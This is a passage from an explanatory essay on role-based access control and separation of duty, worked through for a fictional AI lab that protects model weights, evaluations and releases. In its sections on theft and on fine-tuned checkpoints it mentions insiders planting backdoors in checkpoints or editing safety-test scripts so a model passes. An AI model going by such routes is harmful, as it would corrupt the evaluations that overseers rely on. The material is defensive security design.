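With such a link from Research Lead to Training Engineer, a lead would have to activate Training Engineer before getting access to the weights. Leaving the role inactive limits accidents but not deliberate theft, because all sixteen people can still activate it. Private roles and separate supervisory roles reduce the number of people who can access the weights, so Fernhill should use those first.

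### Three meanings of inheritance

Sandhu's distinction reappeared nine years later in the dispute over the standard. Li and colleagues found that r₁ ⪰ r₂ could mean three different things in the ANSI text. Take Mei, who is a Research Lead and has no other role, and suppose that Research Lead is senior to Training Engineer:

- User inheritance makes Mei an authorized user of Training Engineer. On its own, it lets her activate that role, but she can't read weights while only Research Lead is active.
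- Permission inheritance gives Research Lead the permissions of Training Engineer. On its own, it lets her read weights as a Research Lead, but she is not an authorized user of Training Engineer and can't activate it.
- Activation inheritance switches on Training Engineer whenever she activates Research Lead. On its own, it gives her access to weights only in sessions where Research Lead is active.

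In a system without sessions or constraints, user and permission inheritance have the same effect because all that matters is which permissions Mei has. With sessions, permission inheritance is convenient because Mei doesn't need to know how administrators have arranged the junior roles. User inheritance is better for least privilege because she can activate only a junior role when that is enough for the task.

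In a product with permission inheritance alone, an auditor would see eight names on the list of authorized users for Training Engineer, even though sixteen people could read the weights. Separation-of-duty constraints can miss people for the same reason, as the next two sections explain.

The ANSI standard lets the implementer decide whether activating a senior role also activates its juniors. Li and colleagues inferred from its command definitions that it uses user and permission inheritance without activation inheritance. Even that is uncertain, because the hierarchical component redefines the commands for starting a session and activating a role but leaves CheckAccess unchanged, and CheckAccess looks only for permissions assigned directly to an active role. Read literally, the standard would require Mei to activate Training Engineer before she could read store 3. Fernhill can test how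 a given product behaves by logging in as a Research Lead and trying to open a checkpoint.

Li and colleagues asked that the standard describe the three meanings and recommend when to use each. They suggested, as one approach, always using user and permission inheritance, and adding activation inheritance wherever a session can have several active roles. In *RBAC Standard Rationale*, Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu rejected this. They said that the standard deliberately integrates user and permission inheritance, that one could separate the two in ways Li and colleagues had not considered, and that a hierarchy whose meaning varied with circumstances would confuse practitioners.

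They also disputed the critique's claim that a user can't activate the junior role directly under activation inheritance. They said that the standard allows this and that the rest of the analysis was therefore moot. But the critique was describing a hypothetical case with activation inheritance *alone*, so the correction doesn't refute it. The argument for simplicity is stronger, because a single fixed meaning would be easier to teach and audit than three. But the standard doesn't provide one as long as two conforming products can differ on what happens when Mei activates Research Lead.

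### A temporary link before a release

Hierarchies also cause trouble when they change. Li and colleagues illustrated this with engineers who help with quality assurance before a product release. The same thing could happen at Fernhill. Suppose Research Lead inherits from both Training Engineer and Evaluator. A week before a launch the Evaluators are behind, so the Security Administrator makes Training Engineer senior to Evaluator, and the eight engineers start recording test results. (It is an unwise fix, since they may be recording results for models they trained.)

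ANSI's model stores only the resulting order. It treats a link as immediate if no other role lies between the two ends. Training Engineer now lies between Research Lead and Evaluator, so the original link between those two is no longer immediate. After the launch, the administrator runs DeleteInheritance on the temporary link. The command removes that link and rebuilds the order from the remaining immediate links. Among these three roles, only the link from Research Lead to Training Engineer remains, so the Research Leads lose the Evaluator permissions they had before the launch. The Heads of Research and the Chief Scientist, who inherited those permissions through Research Lead, lose them too.

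The standard also allows a product to preserve indirect relationships when it deletes a link. That would save the Research Leads' access in this case, but it fails from a different starting point. Suppose Research Lead had inherited only from Training Engineer. The temporary link gives Evaluator permissions to the engineers and to all eight managers above them. When the administrator deletes the link, the engineers lose those permissions and the managers keep them. The table counts the people who have Evaluator permissions through the hierarchy at each stage:

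| Research Lead first inherits from | Before | During the launch | After, breaking indirect links | After, preserving them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training Engineer and Evaluator | 8 | 16 | 0 | 8 |
| Training Engineer only | 0 | 16 | 0 | 8 |

Each method gives the right answer in only one of the two rows. No method can get both right by examining the order alone, because both starting points produce the same order during the launch. Li and colleagues therefore proposed storing the links that administrators explicitly add and deriving the order from them. Deleting the temporary link would then restore whichever arrangement existed before.

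Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu replied that the standard treats the hierarchy as a mathematical object and doesn't specify how products represent it. They doubted that changing the hierarchy was the right way to arrange temporary help, and suggested delegation instead. They also wrote that the standard retains implied links after a deletion. That contradicts both the formula for DeleteInheritance, which removes them, and the standard's annex, which lets the implementer choose.

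They are right about temporary help. Fernhill could have assigned the eight engineers to Evaluator for a week and then removed the assignments, without changing the hierarchy. But companies also delete links for other reasons, such as reorganizations, and the same ambiguity arises every time. Li and colleagues' solution requires little, since a product only has to keep a list of the links that administrators have added. If Fernhill's product lacks such a list, the Security Administrator should save a list of the authorized users of every sensitive role before changing the hierarchy and compare it with the authorized users afterwards.

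### Old roles after a change of job

Access can accumulate without any hierarchy when people change teams. Suppose Priya, who is both a Training Engineer and an Evaluator, moves to the release team. The Security Administrator immediately makes her a Release Approver because she can't work without that role. Removing her old roles is less urgent, since her former team may still want her help for a few weeks and people are unlikely to report having too much access. If she still has all three roles a year later, she can alter a checkpoint, record its test results and sign its release.

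Leftover access was a problem before the NIST standard. *A Role-Based Access Control Model and Reference* (1999) describes the risk in systems where users hold permissions individually and an administrator must review every server when a user's responsibilities change. Roles shorten the cleanup, but an administrator still has to do it.

A few forgotten removals each year add up. Suppose three Training Engineers change teams each year, and Fernhill replaces them but never removes their old role assignments. After four years, the role has 8 current and 12 former engineers. Under the original hierarchy, eight managers can also read the weights, so 28 people have access, but only eight of them train models.

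Companies look for such leftovers in periodic access reviews, and the standard's review functions support most of the steps. A reviewer at Fernhill might proceed as follows:

1. Run AssignedUsers on Training Engineer, which returns the people who hold the role directly, and AuthorizedUsers, which adds those who have it through a senior role. In the original example they return 8 and 16 names. A reviewer who runs only the first misses half the readers.
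2. Run AssignedRoles and AuthorizedRoles on each person, and ask the person's current manager whether the job still requires every role.
3. Run RolePermissions on each sensitive role to check that its permissions are still appropriate.
4. Run UserPermissions on people with several roles to see everything they can do in total.

A product with the hierarchy component must provide the first four of these functions. RolePermissions and UserPermissions remain optional, as in the core.

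The standard has no function that takes a file and returns everyone who can open it. The closest is RoleOperationsOnObject, another optional function, which returns what one role may do to one object. To find who can read store 3, the reviewer has to run it for every role, pick out the roles that can read, and combine their members.

Access that comes through the hierarchy can be awkward to remove. If a reviewer decides that Mei shouldn't have Training Engineer, there may be no assignment to delete, because she has the role only through Research Lead. ANSI lets each product's designers decide whether an administrator can remove someone from an inherited role. If Fernhill's product doesn't allow it, Fernhill has to take Research Lead away from Mei or change the hierarchy for all the leads.

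The functions also don't show when or why someone received a role, so the reviewer needs a separate record of who approved each assignment. Moffett and Lupu similarly note that inspecting permissions may reveal that an assignment breaks a rule, but can't prove that whoever made the assignment followed the proper process.

Finding out how much excess access a typical company has requires data, and Schaad, Moffett and Jacob remarked in *The Role-Based Access Control System of a European Bank* that researchers had done little to describe the role systems of large organizations. Fernhill can measure its own excess by comparing the authorized users of each checkpoint store with the store's access logs. If sixteen people could read store 3 last quarter and only five did, the reviewer can ask about the other eleven. Some of them may have a good reason for their access, such as covering for a colleague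 on leave, so the reviewer shouldn't remove access based on the logs alone.

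## What does static separation of duty guarantee?

Under static separation of duty (SSD), the system refuses to give one person a forbidden combination of roles. This can prevent some excess permissions that an access review might not find until someone has had them for months. If Fernhill had barred Training Engineers from also being Release Approvers, the Security Administrator could not have made Priya a Release Approver before removing her Training Engineer role. How much this protects the release depends on each role's permissions, which SSD doesn't restrict.

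### A set of roles and a number

An SSD constraint is a pair (*rs*, *n*), where *rs* is a set of roles and *n* is a number. No user may be authorized for *n* or more roles in the set. ANSI requires *n* to be at least 2 and no larger than the number of roles in the set. Without a role hierarchy, the authorized users of a role are simply its assigned users, and the formal condition is:

for every t ⊆ rs with |t| ≥ n: ⋂ assigned_users(r), taken over every r in t, = ∅

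In other words, if an administrator picks any *n* roles from the set and prints their membership lists, no name appears on all of them. In their critique of the standard, Li and colleagues give an equivalent condition that counts each person's roles instead:

|assigned_roles(u) ∩ rs| < n for every user u

The rule that would have stopped Priya is ({Training Engineer, Release Approver}, 2), which means that no one may hold both roles. Earlier models allowed only rules about pairs of roles. ANSI considered that too restrictive and gave the example of an organization where no one may hold three of the four purchasing roles.

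A product with the SSD component checks the constraints whenever an administrator assigns someone a role. It also checks each new constraint against the existing assignments. If three employees already hold both roles in Priya's rule, the command to create the constraint fails until the administrator has removed one of the two roles from each of them.

### Policies and constraints

In their 2007 paper on mutually exclusive roles, Li and colleagues distinguish separation-of-duty policies from SSD constraints, which the standard's terminology conflates. A separation-of-duty policy is an objective that specifies the *n* permissions a sensitive task requires and a number *k*, and it is satisfied if no *k* − 1 people together have all *n* permissions. An SSD constraint is one mechanism for achieving that objective, and it limits the roles each person can have rather than the permissions a group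 has together.

ANSI calls the constraints "static separation of duty", which wrongly implies that having them is the same as separating duties. Li and colleagues warn that administrators may then write constraints without deciding what they are for, so nobody can tell whether they are sufficient. Fernhill should therefore write down the policy first, starting with the task, then the permissions it requires, then the number of people it must involve.

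Even when a policy is satisfied, it covers only who has access at one moment. Suppose Priya writes checkpoint 40 on Monday. On Wednesday she changes teams, and this time the administrator removes Training Engineer before assigning Release Approver. On Friday she signs the release of checkpoint 40. She never held both roles at once, but she carried out two steps on the same model. Li and colleagues describe the same problem with a purchasing clerk, and suggest clearing unfinished tasks from the system before revoking a permission they involve, or recording who did what.

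To make collusion less likely, ANSI advises giving the separate tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests.

### Three people to release a model

Releasing a model at Fernhill takes four steps, and each step needs one permission that belongs to one role:

- Write the checkpoint (Training Engineer).
- Evaluate it by recording its test results (Evaluator).
- Approve the release by signing it (Release Approver).
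- Deploy the weights (Infrastructure Operator).

Suppose Fernhill requires at least three people for a release, so no two people together may have all four permissions. This restriction works only if the deployment servers reject any model without a recorded result and a signature. If they accept anything an Infrastructure Operator sends, one permission is enough to release a model, however Fernhill distributes the other three.

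The constraint ({Training Engineer, Evaluator, Release Approver}, 2) enforces the policy. Nobody can hold more than one of these roles, so three different people must write, evaluate and approve. Any of them may also be an Infrastructure Operator.

Barring people from holding three of the four roles is less strict, even though the rule covers every step, because two people can still finish the task. Omar could be a Training Engineer and an Infrastructure Operator, while Lena is an Evaluator and a Release Approver. Omar trains the model, Lena records a passing result and signs the release, and Omar deploys it. ANSI's purchasing rule has the same form. If each of its four roles covers one step, it guarantees only that a purchase takes at least two people.

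If a static separation of duty constraint bars anyone from holding *n* or more of *m* roles, each person can hold at most *n* − 1 of them, so filling all *m* roles takes at least *m* / (*n* − 1) people, rounded up.

| Nobody may hold | Most roles per person | Fewest people to cover the set |
|---|---|---|
| Two of Training Engineer, Evaluator and Release Approver | 1 | 3 ÷ 1 = 3 |
| Three of all four roles | 2 | 4 ÷ 2 = 2 |
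| Two of all four roles | 1 | 4 ÷ 1 = 4 |

The set must contain at least (*k* − 1)(*n* − 1) + 1 roles to guarantee at least *k* people. If Fernhill added a fifth step with its own role, it could let each person hold two of the five roles and still guarantee at least three people, because 2 × 2 + 1 = 5.

Li and colleagues use this formula to generate constraints from a policy. For three people and four roles, it produces four possible constraints, each leaving a different role unrestricted. None matches the policy exactly. For example, the constraint on Training Engineer, Evaluator and Release Approver forbids Priya from being both a Training Engineer and an Evaluator. The policy allows this if one colleague is the only Release Approver and another is the only Infrastructure Operator, because a release would still take three people. Li and colleagues proved that this mismatch is unavoidable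 whenever the policy requires more than two people but fewer people than there are roles.

Fernhill therefore has to choose which role to leave unrestricted. Infrastructure Operator seems the best choice, because deploying a model involves no judgment about whether it is safe. If Evaluator were unrestricted, engineers could test models they had trained.

### When a role gains permissions

A year later, a launch is running late, and the Security Administrator gives the Training Engineer role permission to record test results and sign releases. Nobody's roles have changed, so still nobody holds more than one of Training Engineer, Evaluator and Release Approver. But Dana is both a Training Engineer and an Infrastructure Operator, which the constraint allows. She can now write, evaluate and approve through one role and deploy through the other, so she can release a model alone.

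The standard's commands check SSD when an administrator assigns a user, adds a link to the role hierarchy, or creates or changes a constraint. GrantPermission, which adds a permission to a role, is unchanged from core RBAC and has no such check, so a product that follows the standard gives no warning if a new permission undermines the separation. Ferraiolo and Kuhn had already noted in 1992 that compliance with static separation depends on which transactions each role has as well as on who holds the role.

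A new constraint barring anyone from being both a Training Engineer and an Infrastructure Operator would stop Dana from acting alone, but it would not restore the three-person policy. One Training Engineer and one Infrastructure Operator would still have all four permissions between them, even if neither had another role. Li and colleagues proved that, without role hierarchies, no set of SSD constraints can guarantee that a task needs at least *k* people if some *k* − 1 roles together contain every permission the task requires. To restore the policy, Fernhill has to remove the two permissions from Training Engineer.

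### How hard the checks are

Checking a constraint is easy. For each user, the system counts how many roles in the set that user holds. If Fernhill has 300 employees and seven roles, this takes at most 300 × 7 = 2,100 lookups per constraint. When an administrator assigns one person a role, the system needs to check only that person.

Checking the policy directly means searching for *k* − 1 people who together have every permission. Li and colleagues proved this problem is coNP-complete. A problem is in the class coNP if every "no" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, meaning in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's size. Here the proof is a list of *k* − 1 names, which anyone can check by combining those people's permissions and seeing whether all *n* are there. Finding the names is the hard part. "Complete" means a general method that solved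 this problem quickly would yield a quick method for every problem in coNP.

The proof uses set covering, the problem of deciding whether *B* sets from a given collection can together cover every item. Li and colleagues treat each item as a permission and each set as a person who has the permissions in it, and they let *k* be *B* + 1. The policy then fails exactly when *B* people together have every permission, which is when *B* sets cover every item. A fast way to check the policy would therefore also solve set covering quickly, and set covering is among the hardest problems in NP, the class of problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs.

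Fernhill might instead want to verify once that its constraints enforce the policy, whatever roles people receive later. That problem is also coNP-complete, even when every constraint forbids just one pair of roles and the policy only requires that nobody can do the whole task alone.

This is difficult because several roles may offer the same permission. In Li and colleagues' version of the purchasing example, both Engineering and Quality can place orders, and Finance authorizes payments. To stop one person from doing both, the company must bar members of Finance from both of the other roles. If it bars them only from Engineering, one person can place an order through Quality and authorize payment through Finance. With dozens of permissions, the reviewer must check whether any combination of roles grants every permission without including a forbidden pair.

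This is a form of satisfiability (SAT), the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values meets a list of logical conditions. Each role becomes a variable that is true if an imagined user holds it. Each permission becomes a condition that at least one of the roles granting it is true, and each forbidden pair becomes a condition that at least one of its two roles is false. A choice of values that meets all the conditions describes a user who obeys every constraint and still has every permission. Li and colleagues proved that the verification problem is hard by translating in the other direction, turning a restricted kind of SAT problem that is as hard as the general one into roles, permissions and forbidden pairs.

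These results show that a fast general method for the checks exists only if P = NP, that is, if computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. That question is still open, as the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow noted in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026). The results don't show that the checks must take exponential time. An OpenAI algorithm refuted the exponential time hypothesis, the assumption that SAT takes exponential time, in October 2026, as Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The refutation makes no practical difference to access reviews, because the algorithm tries every possibility on any input small enough to fit in a computer's memory, as Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*. Existing SAT programs do much better, and Li and colleagues recommend them for verifying constraints because they solve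 most instances efficiently.

A direct check of the policy is also practical when *k* is small. For a two-person policy, the system looks at each person's permissions separately. For a three-person policy, it looks at every pair. The number of groups to examine among Fernhill's 300 employees is:

| People the policy requires (*k*) | Size of group to check | Number of groups |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 300 |
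| 3 | 2 | 44,850 |
| 4 | 3 | 4,455,100 |
| 11 | 10 | about 1.4 quintillion |

An ordinary laptop can handle the first three rows. A policy can't require more people than the task has permissions, so *k* can't exceed four for the four-step release. After a single new assignment, only pairs that include the person who received it can newly break a three-person policy, so only 299 pairs need checking.

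The constraints have more of an advantage in larger organizations. Li and colleagues cite a European bank with about 40,000 users and 1,300 roles, which would have roughly 800 million pairs of users. They think the most promising approach is to generate constraints from the policy and then check only the constraints, because user assignments change more often than anything else in the system. Fernhill is small enough to use the constraint to block bad assignments and also run the direct check before any change to a role's permissions. That check would have flagged Dana before the administrator's change took effect. The check relies on the optional UserPermissions function, so Fernhill needs a product that includes it.

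### Permissions that several roles share

In *Mutual Exclusion of Roles as Means of Implementing Separation of Duty* (1997), Kuhn studied the conditions permissions must meet for exclusive roles to work. His safety condition is that no user may have every permission a task requires, which is a policy with *k* = 2.

Exclusive roles can fail this condition when other roles offer the same permissions. Suppose Fernhill makes Training Engineer and Evaluator exclusive. An Evaluator can read the test-results database and append to it. Auditors can also read the database, and Researchers can append to it to record their experiments. A Training Engineer who is also an Auditor and a Researcher can then do everything an Evaluator can do without holding that role.

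Kuhn compared several degrees of sharing, of which two matter most:

- Under partial exclusion, each of two exclusive roles must have at least one permission that the other lacks. This is necessary for safety, because if one role contained everything in the other, keeping them apart would achieve nothing. It is not sufficient, because other roles may still offer the missing permissions.
- Under complete exclusion, a permission that belongs to an exclusive role may not belong to any other role. This is sufficient if nobody may hold two exclusive roles and the task's permissions are divided among such roles.

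Complete exclusion would have prevented Dana's case. The permissions to evaluate and approve already belonged to exclusive roles, so the administrator could not have added them to Training Engineer. But complete exclusion would also stop Auditors from reading the test-results database, which they may need to do. A narrower rule is enough for the release policy. Fernhill can keep each of the four release permissions in exactly one role and let roles share the others.

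The standard can't express even this narrower rule, because its constraints apply only to the roles people hold or activate. Sandhu and colleagues had proposed in RBAC96 that companies restrict permission assignments as well. If Fernhill's product has no such feature, a script could search the permission assignments for any release permission assigned to two roles.

### Exclusive roles in a hierarchy

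When there is a role hierarchy, ANSI redefines SSD to count authorized users instead of assigned users, so that people can't acquire a forbidden combination by inheriting it. A role therefore can't be exclusive with one it inherits from, since everyone in the senior role would break the rule. If Training Engineer and Evaluator had been exclusive, the temporary link that made Training Engineer senior to Evaluator before a launch would have failed, because it would have authorized all eight engineers for both roles.

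Suppose Fernhill puts its training and testing teams under one manager and makes Head of Research senior to both Training Engineer and Evaluator. Anyone in that role is an authorized user of two exclusive roles, so nobody may hold it. If the role already has members, the system accepts the first link and rejects the second. If it has no members, ANSI's rules allow both links, and Fernhill ends up with a role that it can't assign to anyone. Kuhn's model is stricter and doesn't allow such a role to exist, so a system with any exclusive roles can't have a "root" role that inherits all the others. Two exclusive roles may still share a junior role, so both can inherit access to the staff handbook and calendar from Employee.

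ANSI's formula for assigning users doesn't fully implement this rule. The accompanying text requires every SSD constraint to hold after the assignment, but the formula adds the user to the assigned role and not to the roles below it. Read literally, the formula would let Fernhill assign someone to the empty Head of Research role. A buyer can test a product by creating such a role and trying to assign a dummy user to it.

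In a product with permission inheritance alone, the Head of Research could write checkpoints and record test results without counting as a Training Engineer or an Evaluator. Li and colleagues point out that this circumvents SSD, because the system finds no one who holds two exclusive roles. The standard's definition of a hierarchy rules this out, but an administrator can produce the same effect in any product by copying permissions into the senior role. A direct check of the policy catches both cases because it examines people's permissions, however they got them.

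Fernhill can avoid the conflict by keeping Head of Research in the separate supervisory branch, where it inherits from neither team's role.

### Theft takes one step

SSD works best against untested releases, because a release takes several steps that can be assigned to different people. It also gives some protection against sabotage. A Training Engineer can write a poisoned checkpoint alone, but other people must test and approve it before it reaches customers, and one of them may notice the problem.

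Anyone with permission to read store 3 can steal the weights in it by copying them, without a colleague's help. Under Li and colleagues' definition, a separation of duty policy must require at least two people, but no more people than the task has permissions. This theft takes only one permission, so no such policy exists for it. No constraint on roles can help either, because a single role already contains that permission. Even if Fernhill forbade its eight Training Engineers to hold any other role, each could still take the weights alone.

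Fernhill could try to add a second step by blocking transfers out of its training network and giving the permission to export files to a different role. Theft would then require both reading and exporting, and SSD could prevent anyone from being assigned both roles. But this works only if every route out of the network requires the export permission, and an engineer who runs programs on the training machines has many opportunities to look for one that doesn't.

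The more reliable solution is to require two people for each read, as Needham's lock requires two keys. Under two-party authorization, the store releases a checkpoint only after a second person approves that particular request. Reading the weights then takes two permissions, one to request and one to approve, and Fernhill can use SSD to ensure that nobody has both.

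## What does dynamic separation of duty add?

Static constraints forbid some harmless work. If Fernhill bars Training Engineers from being Release Approvers, Priya can't approve a checkpoint she has never touched, even if she is the best person to judge it. Dynamic separation of duty (DSD) lets her hold both roles but limits when she can use them. The standard's version protects more against accidents than against deliberate misuse by Priya. An older kind of rule, once given the same name, does more to stop people from approving their own work.

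### A limit on active roles

A DSD constraint is a pair (*rs*, *n*), like an SSD constraint, but it counts the roles active in a session instead of the roles a person holds. Li and colleagues give a short form in their critique of the standard:

|session_roles(s) ∩ rs| < n for every session s

The system applies this test when a user starts a session and whenever the user activates another role. Under ({Training Engineer, Release Approver}, 2), Priya may activate either role but not both at once.

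ANSI's example is a shop employee who is both a Cashier and a Cashier Supervisor. Supervisors acknowledge corrections to a cashier's open cash drawer, so nobody should act in both roles at once. To act as a supervisor, the employee must first drop the Cashier role, which forces the drawer closed. The protection depends on the drawer being closed, but the standard's command for dropping a role only removes it from the session, so the shop's own software has to close the drawer.

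ANSI describes DSD as limiting the roles a user can activate "within or across" sessions, but its formula and commands examine one session at a time. Priya could therefore have both roles active at once in separate sessions. To prevent this, the system would have to combine the active roles from all of a user's sessions before counting:

|(⋃ session_roles(s)) ∩ rs| < n, with the union taken over every s where session_users(s) = u

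A single system can do this easily, but Fernhill's separate systems would have to share their session records.

### One person, one role at a time

Even the stricter formula wouldn't stop Priya from releasing a model alone. Suppose Fernhill relies only on DSD, gives her all four release roles, and lets her activate one at a time. She activates Training Engineer, writes checkpoint 40 and logs out. She logs in as an Evaluator and records a passing result. She then logs in twice more to sign the release and deploy the weights, obeying the constraint in every session.

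Li and colleagues raised this objection in their paper on mutually exclusive roles. Each session belongs to one user, so a task that needs several people also needs several sessions, and a limit on each session can't ensure that different people take part. They describe a user who ends one session and starts another, but Priya, like the cashier, can drop one role and activate the next in the same session.

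They conclude that DSD doesn't enforce separation of duty and that its real motive is least privilege. ANSI partly agrees in its rationale. It presents DSD as extra support for least privilege, because users have different permissions at different times and lose each one when the duty ends. ANSI calls this "timely revocation of trust". It also recommends DSD for roles that are harmless separately but conflict when active together, and says that DSD usually gives a company more flexibility than SSD.

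The cashier's roles fit that description because the conflict ends when the drawer closes. But a checkpoint still exists after Priya drops the Training Engineer role, and she can approve it an hour later. So DSD is a poor substitute for assigning the roles to different people when one role produces something the other acts on.

### Mistakes and stolen access

DSD does limit accidents. Sessions let Priya leave a role inactive, and DSD can require her to. DSD also applies to the default roles at login, so a product can't start her session with two exclusive roles active.

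Suppose Fernhill makes Training Engineer and Evaluator dynamically exclusive. While recording test results, Priya runs a plotting script that someone has tampered with. The script can add false results, but it can't overwrite a checkpoint, because her session doesn't have that permission. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) gives a similar example involving a Trojan horse, a harmful program disguised as a useful one. The program approves an order that its creator placed, without the supposed approver knowing.

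The protection against stolen access depends on what the thief has. Someone with Priya's password can log in and use her roles one after another. Someone who takes over an open session starts with only its active roles, but can switch roles as easily as Priya can, because the standard's command for activating a role doesn't require new proof of identity.

Fernhill could make this harder by requiring Priya to confirm the activation on a separate device. Adage, the authorization system that Simon and Zurko were building, similarly let an administrator require users to acknowledge every action in a role, only its activation, or nothing. Simon and Zurko warned that people would look for ways around burdensome procedures, so Fernhill should probably require confirmation for Training Engineer and Release Approver but not for Researcher.

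### Inheriting permissions without activating a role

Role hierarchies create another loophole, which Li and colleagues describe in their critique. Suppose Research Lead inherits from Training Engineer, and a new role, Release Manager, inherits from Release Approver. Mei holds both senior roles and activates them together:

session_roles(s) = {Research Lead, Release Manager}

The constraint covers only Training Engineer and Release Approver, so the system finds neither restricted role active in Mei's session and allows it. If the product gives senior roles the permissions of junior roles without activating the junior roles, Mei can write a checkpoint and sign its release in the same session.

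Activation inheritance fixes this, because the two senior roles would activate both junior roles and bring the count to two. Adding the senior roles to the constraint would also stop Mei, but it wouldn't work for a single role that inherits from both Training Engineer and Release Approver. That role would count as one, which is below the limit. A more reliable test counts every restricted role that is active or junior to an active role:

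|{r ∈ rs : q ⪰ r for some q ∈ session_roles(s)}| < n

ANSI adapted SSD to hierarchies but didn't change the DSD test in the same way.

### Checking who did the earlier steps

"Dynamic separation of duty" used to refer mainly to history-based separation, which checks who performed the earlier steps on a particular item before allowing the next. According to Li and colleagues' paper on exclusive roles, Ferraiolo and Kuhn used the term for dynamic enforcement in 1992. In 1995 they and a coauthor redefined it as a ban on activating exclusive roles at the same time, and the standard adopted that meaning.

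In *Transaction control expressions for separation of duties*, Sandhu (1988) proposed attaching to each item a list of the steps it must go through. In *Separation of Duties in Computerized Information Systems*, Sandhu (1990) explained the idea by comparing it with paper forms. A form carries the signatures of everyone who has handled it, whereas a computer usually keeps a record's history in a separate audit log.

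Sandhu's example is a voucher that a clerk prepares, a supervisor approves and a clerk uses to issue a check. At first the voucher lists only the role needed for each step. When Tom prepares it and Dick approves it, their names replace the first two roles. If Tom then tries to issue the check, the system refuses because he has already performed a step, but another clerk, Harry, can do it. Tom can still issue checks for vouchers that other people prepared. A checkpoint at Fernhill could carry a similar list:

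| Step | Before training | After evaluation | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write | Any Training Engineer | Priya | Priya |
| Evaluate | Any Evaluator | Lena | Lena |
| Approve | Any Release Approver | Any Release Approver except Priya and Lena | Omar |
| Deploy | Any Infrastructure Operator | Any Infrastructure Operator except Priya and Lena | Dana |

This works because a voucher or a release has only a few steps. A bank account may have hundreds of debits and credits, and a company with a few dozen clerks can't assign a different clerk to each. Sandhu therefore kept full histories only for short-lived items such as vouchers, and let accounts change only as a result of steps on those items. Similarly, Fernhill could let its public servers load new weights only as the last step of a release.

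In *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), Nash and Poland argued for such rules from how offices work. A purchasing officer may enter invoices when the clerks fall behind, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one, but nobody verifies an invoice they entered. Under their rule, a person may perform a step on an item if they have permission for that kind of step and haven't performed any other step on the same item. They suggested a label with a space for each step, where the system enters the name of whoever performs it. If someone later changes the data in a way that invalidates a step, the system clears the name and somebody must repeat the step.

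Simon and Zurko brought these ideas together in a classification with five kinds of separation:

- Static: nobody may hold both restricted roles.
- Simple dynamic: a person may hold both roles but not activate them at the same time. This is the standard's DSD.
- Object-based: a person may have both roles active but may not act on an item they have already acted on. This is Nash and Poland's rule.
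- Operational: a person may hold several restricted roles if those roles together don't cover every step of the task.
- History-based: a person's roles may cover every step, but the person may not perform every step on the same item.

For Fernhill's four-step release, the object-based rule requires four people. The history-based rule, as Simon and Zurko define it, requires only two, because it only forbids one person from doing all four steps. Priya could write, evaluate and approve her own checkpoint and leave the deployment to Dana. Fernhill therefore needs to specify which steps must be done by different people.

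### Approving other people's checkpoints

The most useful such rule for Fernhill is that whoever wrote a checkpoint may not approve it but may approve others. To enforce it, the release software needs a history, *H*, with an entry (person, action, item) for each step. A person *u* may approve checkpoint *c* only if *u* has the Release Approver role active and

(u, write, c) ∉ H

Suppose Priya and Omar are both Training Engineers and Release Approvers. The rule works as follows:

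1. Priya writes checkpoint 40, and the system adds (Priya, write, 40) to *H*.
2. Omar writes checkpoint 41, and the system adds (Omar, write, 41).
3. Lena tests both and records passing results.
4. Priya asks to approve checkpoint 41. *H* has no entry for her writing it, so the system accepts her signature and adds (Priya, approve, 41).
5. Priya asks to approve checkpoint 40. The system finds her entry from step 1 and refuses.
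6. Omar approves checkpoint 40.

SSD would have stopped either of them from holding both roles, while DSD would have let Priya approve both checkpoints after switching roles. The history also covers people who change teams, because Priya's entry remains after she stops being a Training Engineer. But the rule doesn't stop Priya and Omar from agreeing to approve each other's checkpoints without looking at them.

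Simon and Zurko describe the history as a three-dimensional table of people, actions and items, with a yes or no in each cell. For 300 employees, four actions and 1,000 checkpoints, the table has 1.2 million cells and takes up about 150 kilobytes. It is therefore easy to store, but keeping the entries accurate takes more care.

The rule fails if Priya approves checkpoint 41 and then overwrites it. Fernhill could clear the approval whenever the file changes, as Nash and Poland suggest, or save every change as a new version. *ContextNest* (2026) takes the second approach for documents that AI agents use. In its governed mode, nobody may publish a version they wrote, whatever their rank. The system enforces this in the programming interface that changes a document's status, so a faulty or altered client can't bypass it. In ungoverned mode, authors can publish their own documents.

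An account name also may not identify the person who did the work. A training job usually saves checkpoints automatically, perhaps under an account named "training-service". If *H* contains only that name, Priya can approve the checkpoint from her own job. The history must record who started the job, and the system must treat all of a person's accounts as one person. Simon and Zurko's system could group accounts this way, but an administrator had to verify outside the system that the group was complete.

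Automation raises a similar problem for evaluation. Sandhu argued that when programs make the decisions, separation of duty should apply to the people who write, maintain and install them. In the voucher example, no programmer should be able to modify the programs for all three steps. If a script decides whether a model passes its safety tests, Fernhill should record changes to the script as part of the evaluation. Otherwise Priya could edit the script to make her own model pass without acting as an Evaluator.

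Nash and Poland also let a second person take responsibility for an earlier step by repeating it. The second person's name then replaces the first's on the record, and the first person is free to perform a later step. Sandhu went further and allowed the system to change the name without anyone repeating the work. This is reasonable for an invoice that the second person can compare with the paper original, but dangerous for model weights, because Omar can't verify Priya's checkpoint by reading the numbers. Fernhill can let another Evaluator repeat a test, but it shouldn't let anyone take over authorship of a checkpoint.

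### Fine-tuned and merged checkpoints

Suppose Omar fine-tunes checkpoint 40 (trains it a little further on a smaller dataset) and saves the result as checkpoint 44. Priya didn't write checkpoint 44, so the rule lets her approve it, although nearly everything in it may come from her work. If she planted a backdoor in checkpoint 40, it could still be in checkpoint 44.

The rule therefore needs to consider ancestors. Dana writes checkpoint 45 in a separate run, and Mei merges 44 and 45 by averaging their weights to produce checkpoint 46. Its parents are 44 and 45, and 40 is a more distant ancestor. A stricter rule would let *u* approve *c* only if

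(u, write, a) ∉ H for c itself and every ancestor a of c

This excludes Mei, Omar, Dana and Priya from approving checkpoint 46. Sandhu used a similar rule across related records. A supervisor who created an account shouldn't approve checks for it, and the system can enforce this because the account's record keeps the creator's name.

Test results and signatures shouldn't pass from parent to child in the same way. Fine-tuning can change a model's behavior, so checkpoint 44 needs its own evaluation and approval even if checkpoint 40 passed both.

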